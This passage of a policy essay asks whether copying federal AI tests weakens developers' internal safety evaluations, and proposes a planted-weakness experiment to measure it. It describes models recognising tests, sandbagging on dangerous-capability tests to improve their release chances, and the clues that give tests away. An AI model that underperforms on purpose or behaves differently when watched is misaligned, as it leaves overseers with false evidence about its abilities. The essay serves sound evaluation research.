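Federal guidance shows little sign so far of having lowered the leading developers' standards. Anthropic weakened its central safety commitment in February 2026, but it cited its competitors as the reason. In October it began giving the evaluators at METR employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)), which goes beyond anything in AI 800-1. The guidance is also voluntary and mostly in draft, so developers have hardly had time to treat it as a ceiling. They will be more likely to do so if regulators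 or courts start to accept the federal practices as proof of reasonable care.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Testers may also find this harder to notice, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic has warned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities (Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model could do this because a person told it to, or on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

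Copying federal tests makes the problem of models recognising tests worse. Models detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem planted to test a particular behaviour. If the internal and federal tests share software, invented company names or a style of obstacle, the same clue can reveal both. The two results will then agree, and a validator would be wrong to treat that as confirmation.

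OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some evidence on how much test recognition distorts results, by comparing models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. Recognition therefore seems to distort models' scores more than their ranking. That is tolerable for a company choosing between two versions of a model, but not for one trying to show that a model is under a threshold. The study also concerned behaviour, and a model that hides an ability might look safer in tests than it is.

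Internal teams can build tests from real use, which federal testers usually cannot. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. When it tests agents, another AI model simulates the tools' replies. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. Even these tests contain clues that the model is being tested, and OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. But the clues will differ from those in a federal test. A company can also run the same tasks in two settings, one that resembles the federal test and one based on its own traffic, and treat any large difference in scores as a warning about both results.

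### Direct evidence, and a study that could supply more

The best direct evidence would be a comparison of a company's results with the government's for the same model under the same conditions. No one is required to publish such a comparison, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 red-teaming don't compare scores.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August, according to OpenAI. The exercise shows that rivals can exchange tests without serious trouble, but neither company was following a federal method. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such a review can find errors in an evaluation, but it can't show whether federal methods made the evaluation better, because nobody has done the same evaluation another way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy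 third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as additional evidence for the company's claims about a model, and for that purpose a differently designed test is more useful than a copy.

An experiment could directly measure how copying federal tests affects internal evaluation. A developer would plant 200 weaknesses in copies of a model, such as a filter that ignores one kind of encoding, or a hacking skill that appears only when the model has a certain tool. Three teams with equal budgets would look for them: a federal team, an internal team that follows the federal guidance, and an internal team that designs its own tests. Each team would record its findings before seeing the others' results.

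Under the miss rates and correlation assumed at the start, the federal team would miss 40 of the 200 weaknesses. The team with its own methods would miss 60, but the federal team would catch all but 12 of those. The team that copied would miss 40, and the federal team would also miss 24 of those. The difference between 12 and 24 out of 40 is too large to put down to chance, although 40 cases are too few to measure it precisely. If the real figures were closer together, copying would be the better choice even for a company that expects a federal test.

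Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the developer should add any weaknesses that outsiders discover after release. The federal centre could publish the totals without revealing any tasks. The New York Fed's economists needed only three years of published projections to make their comparison.
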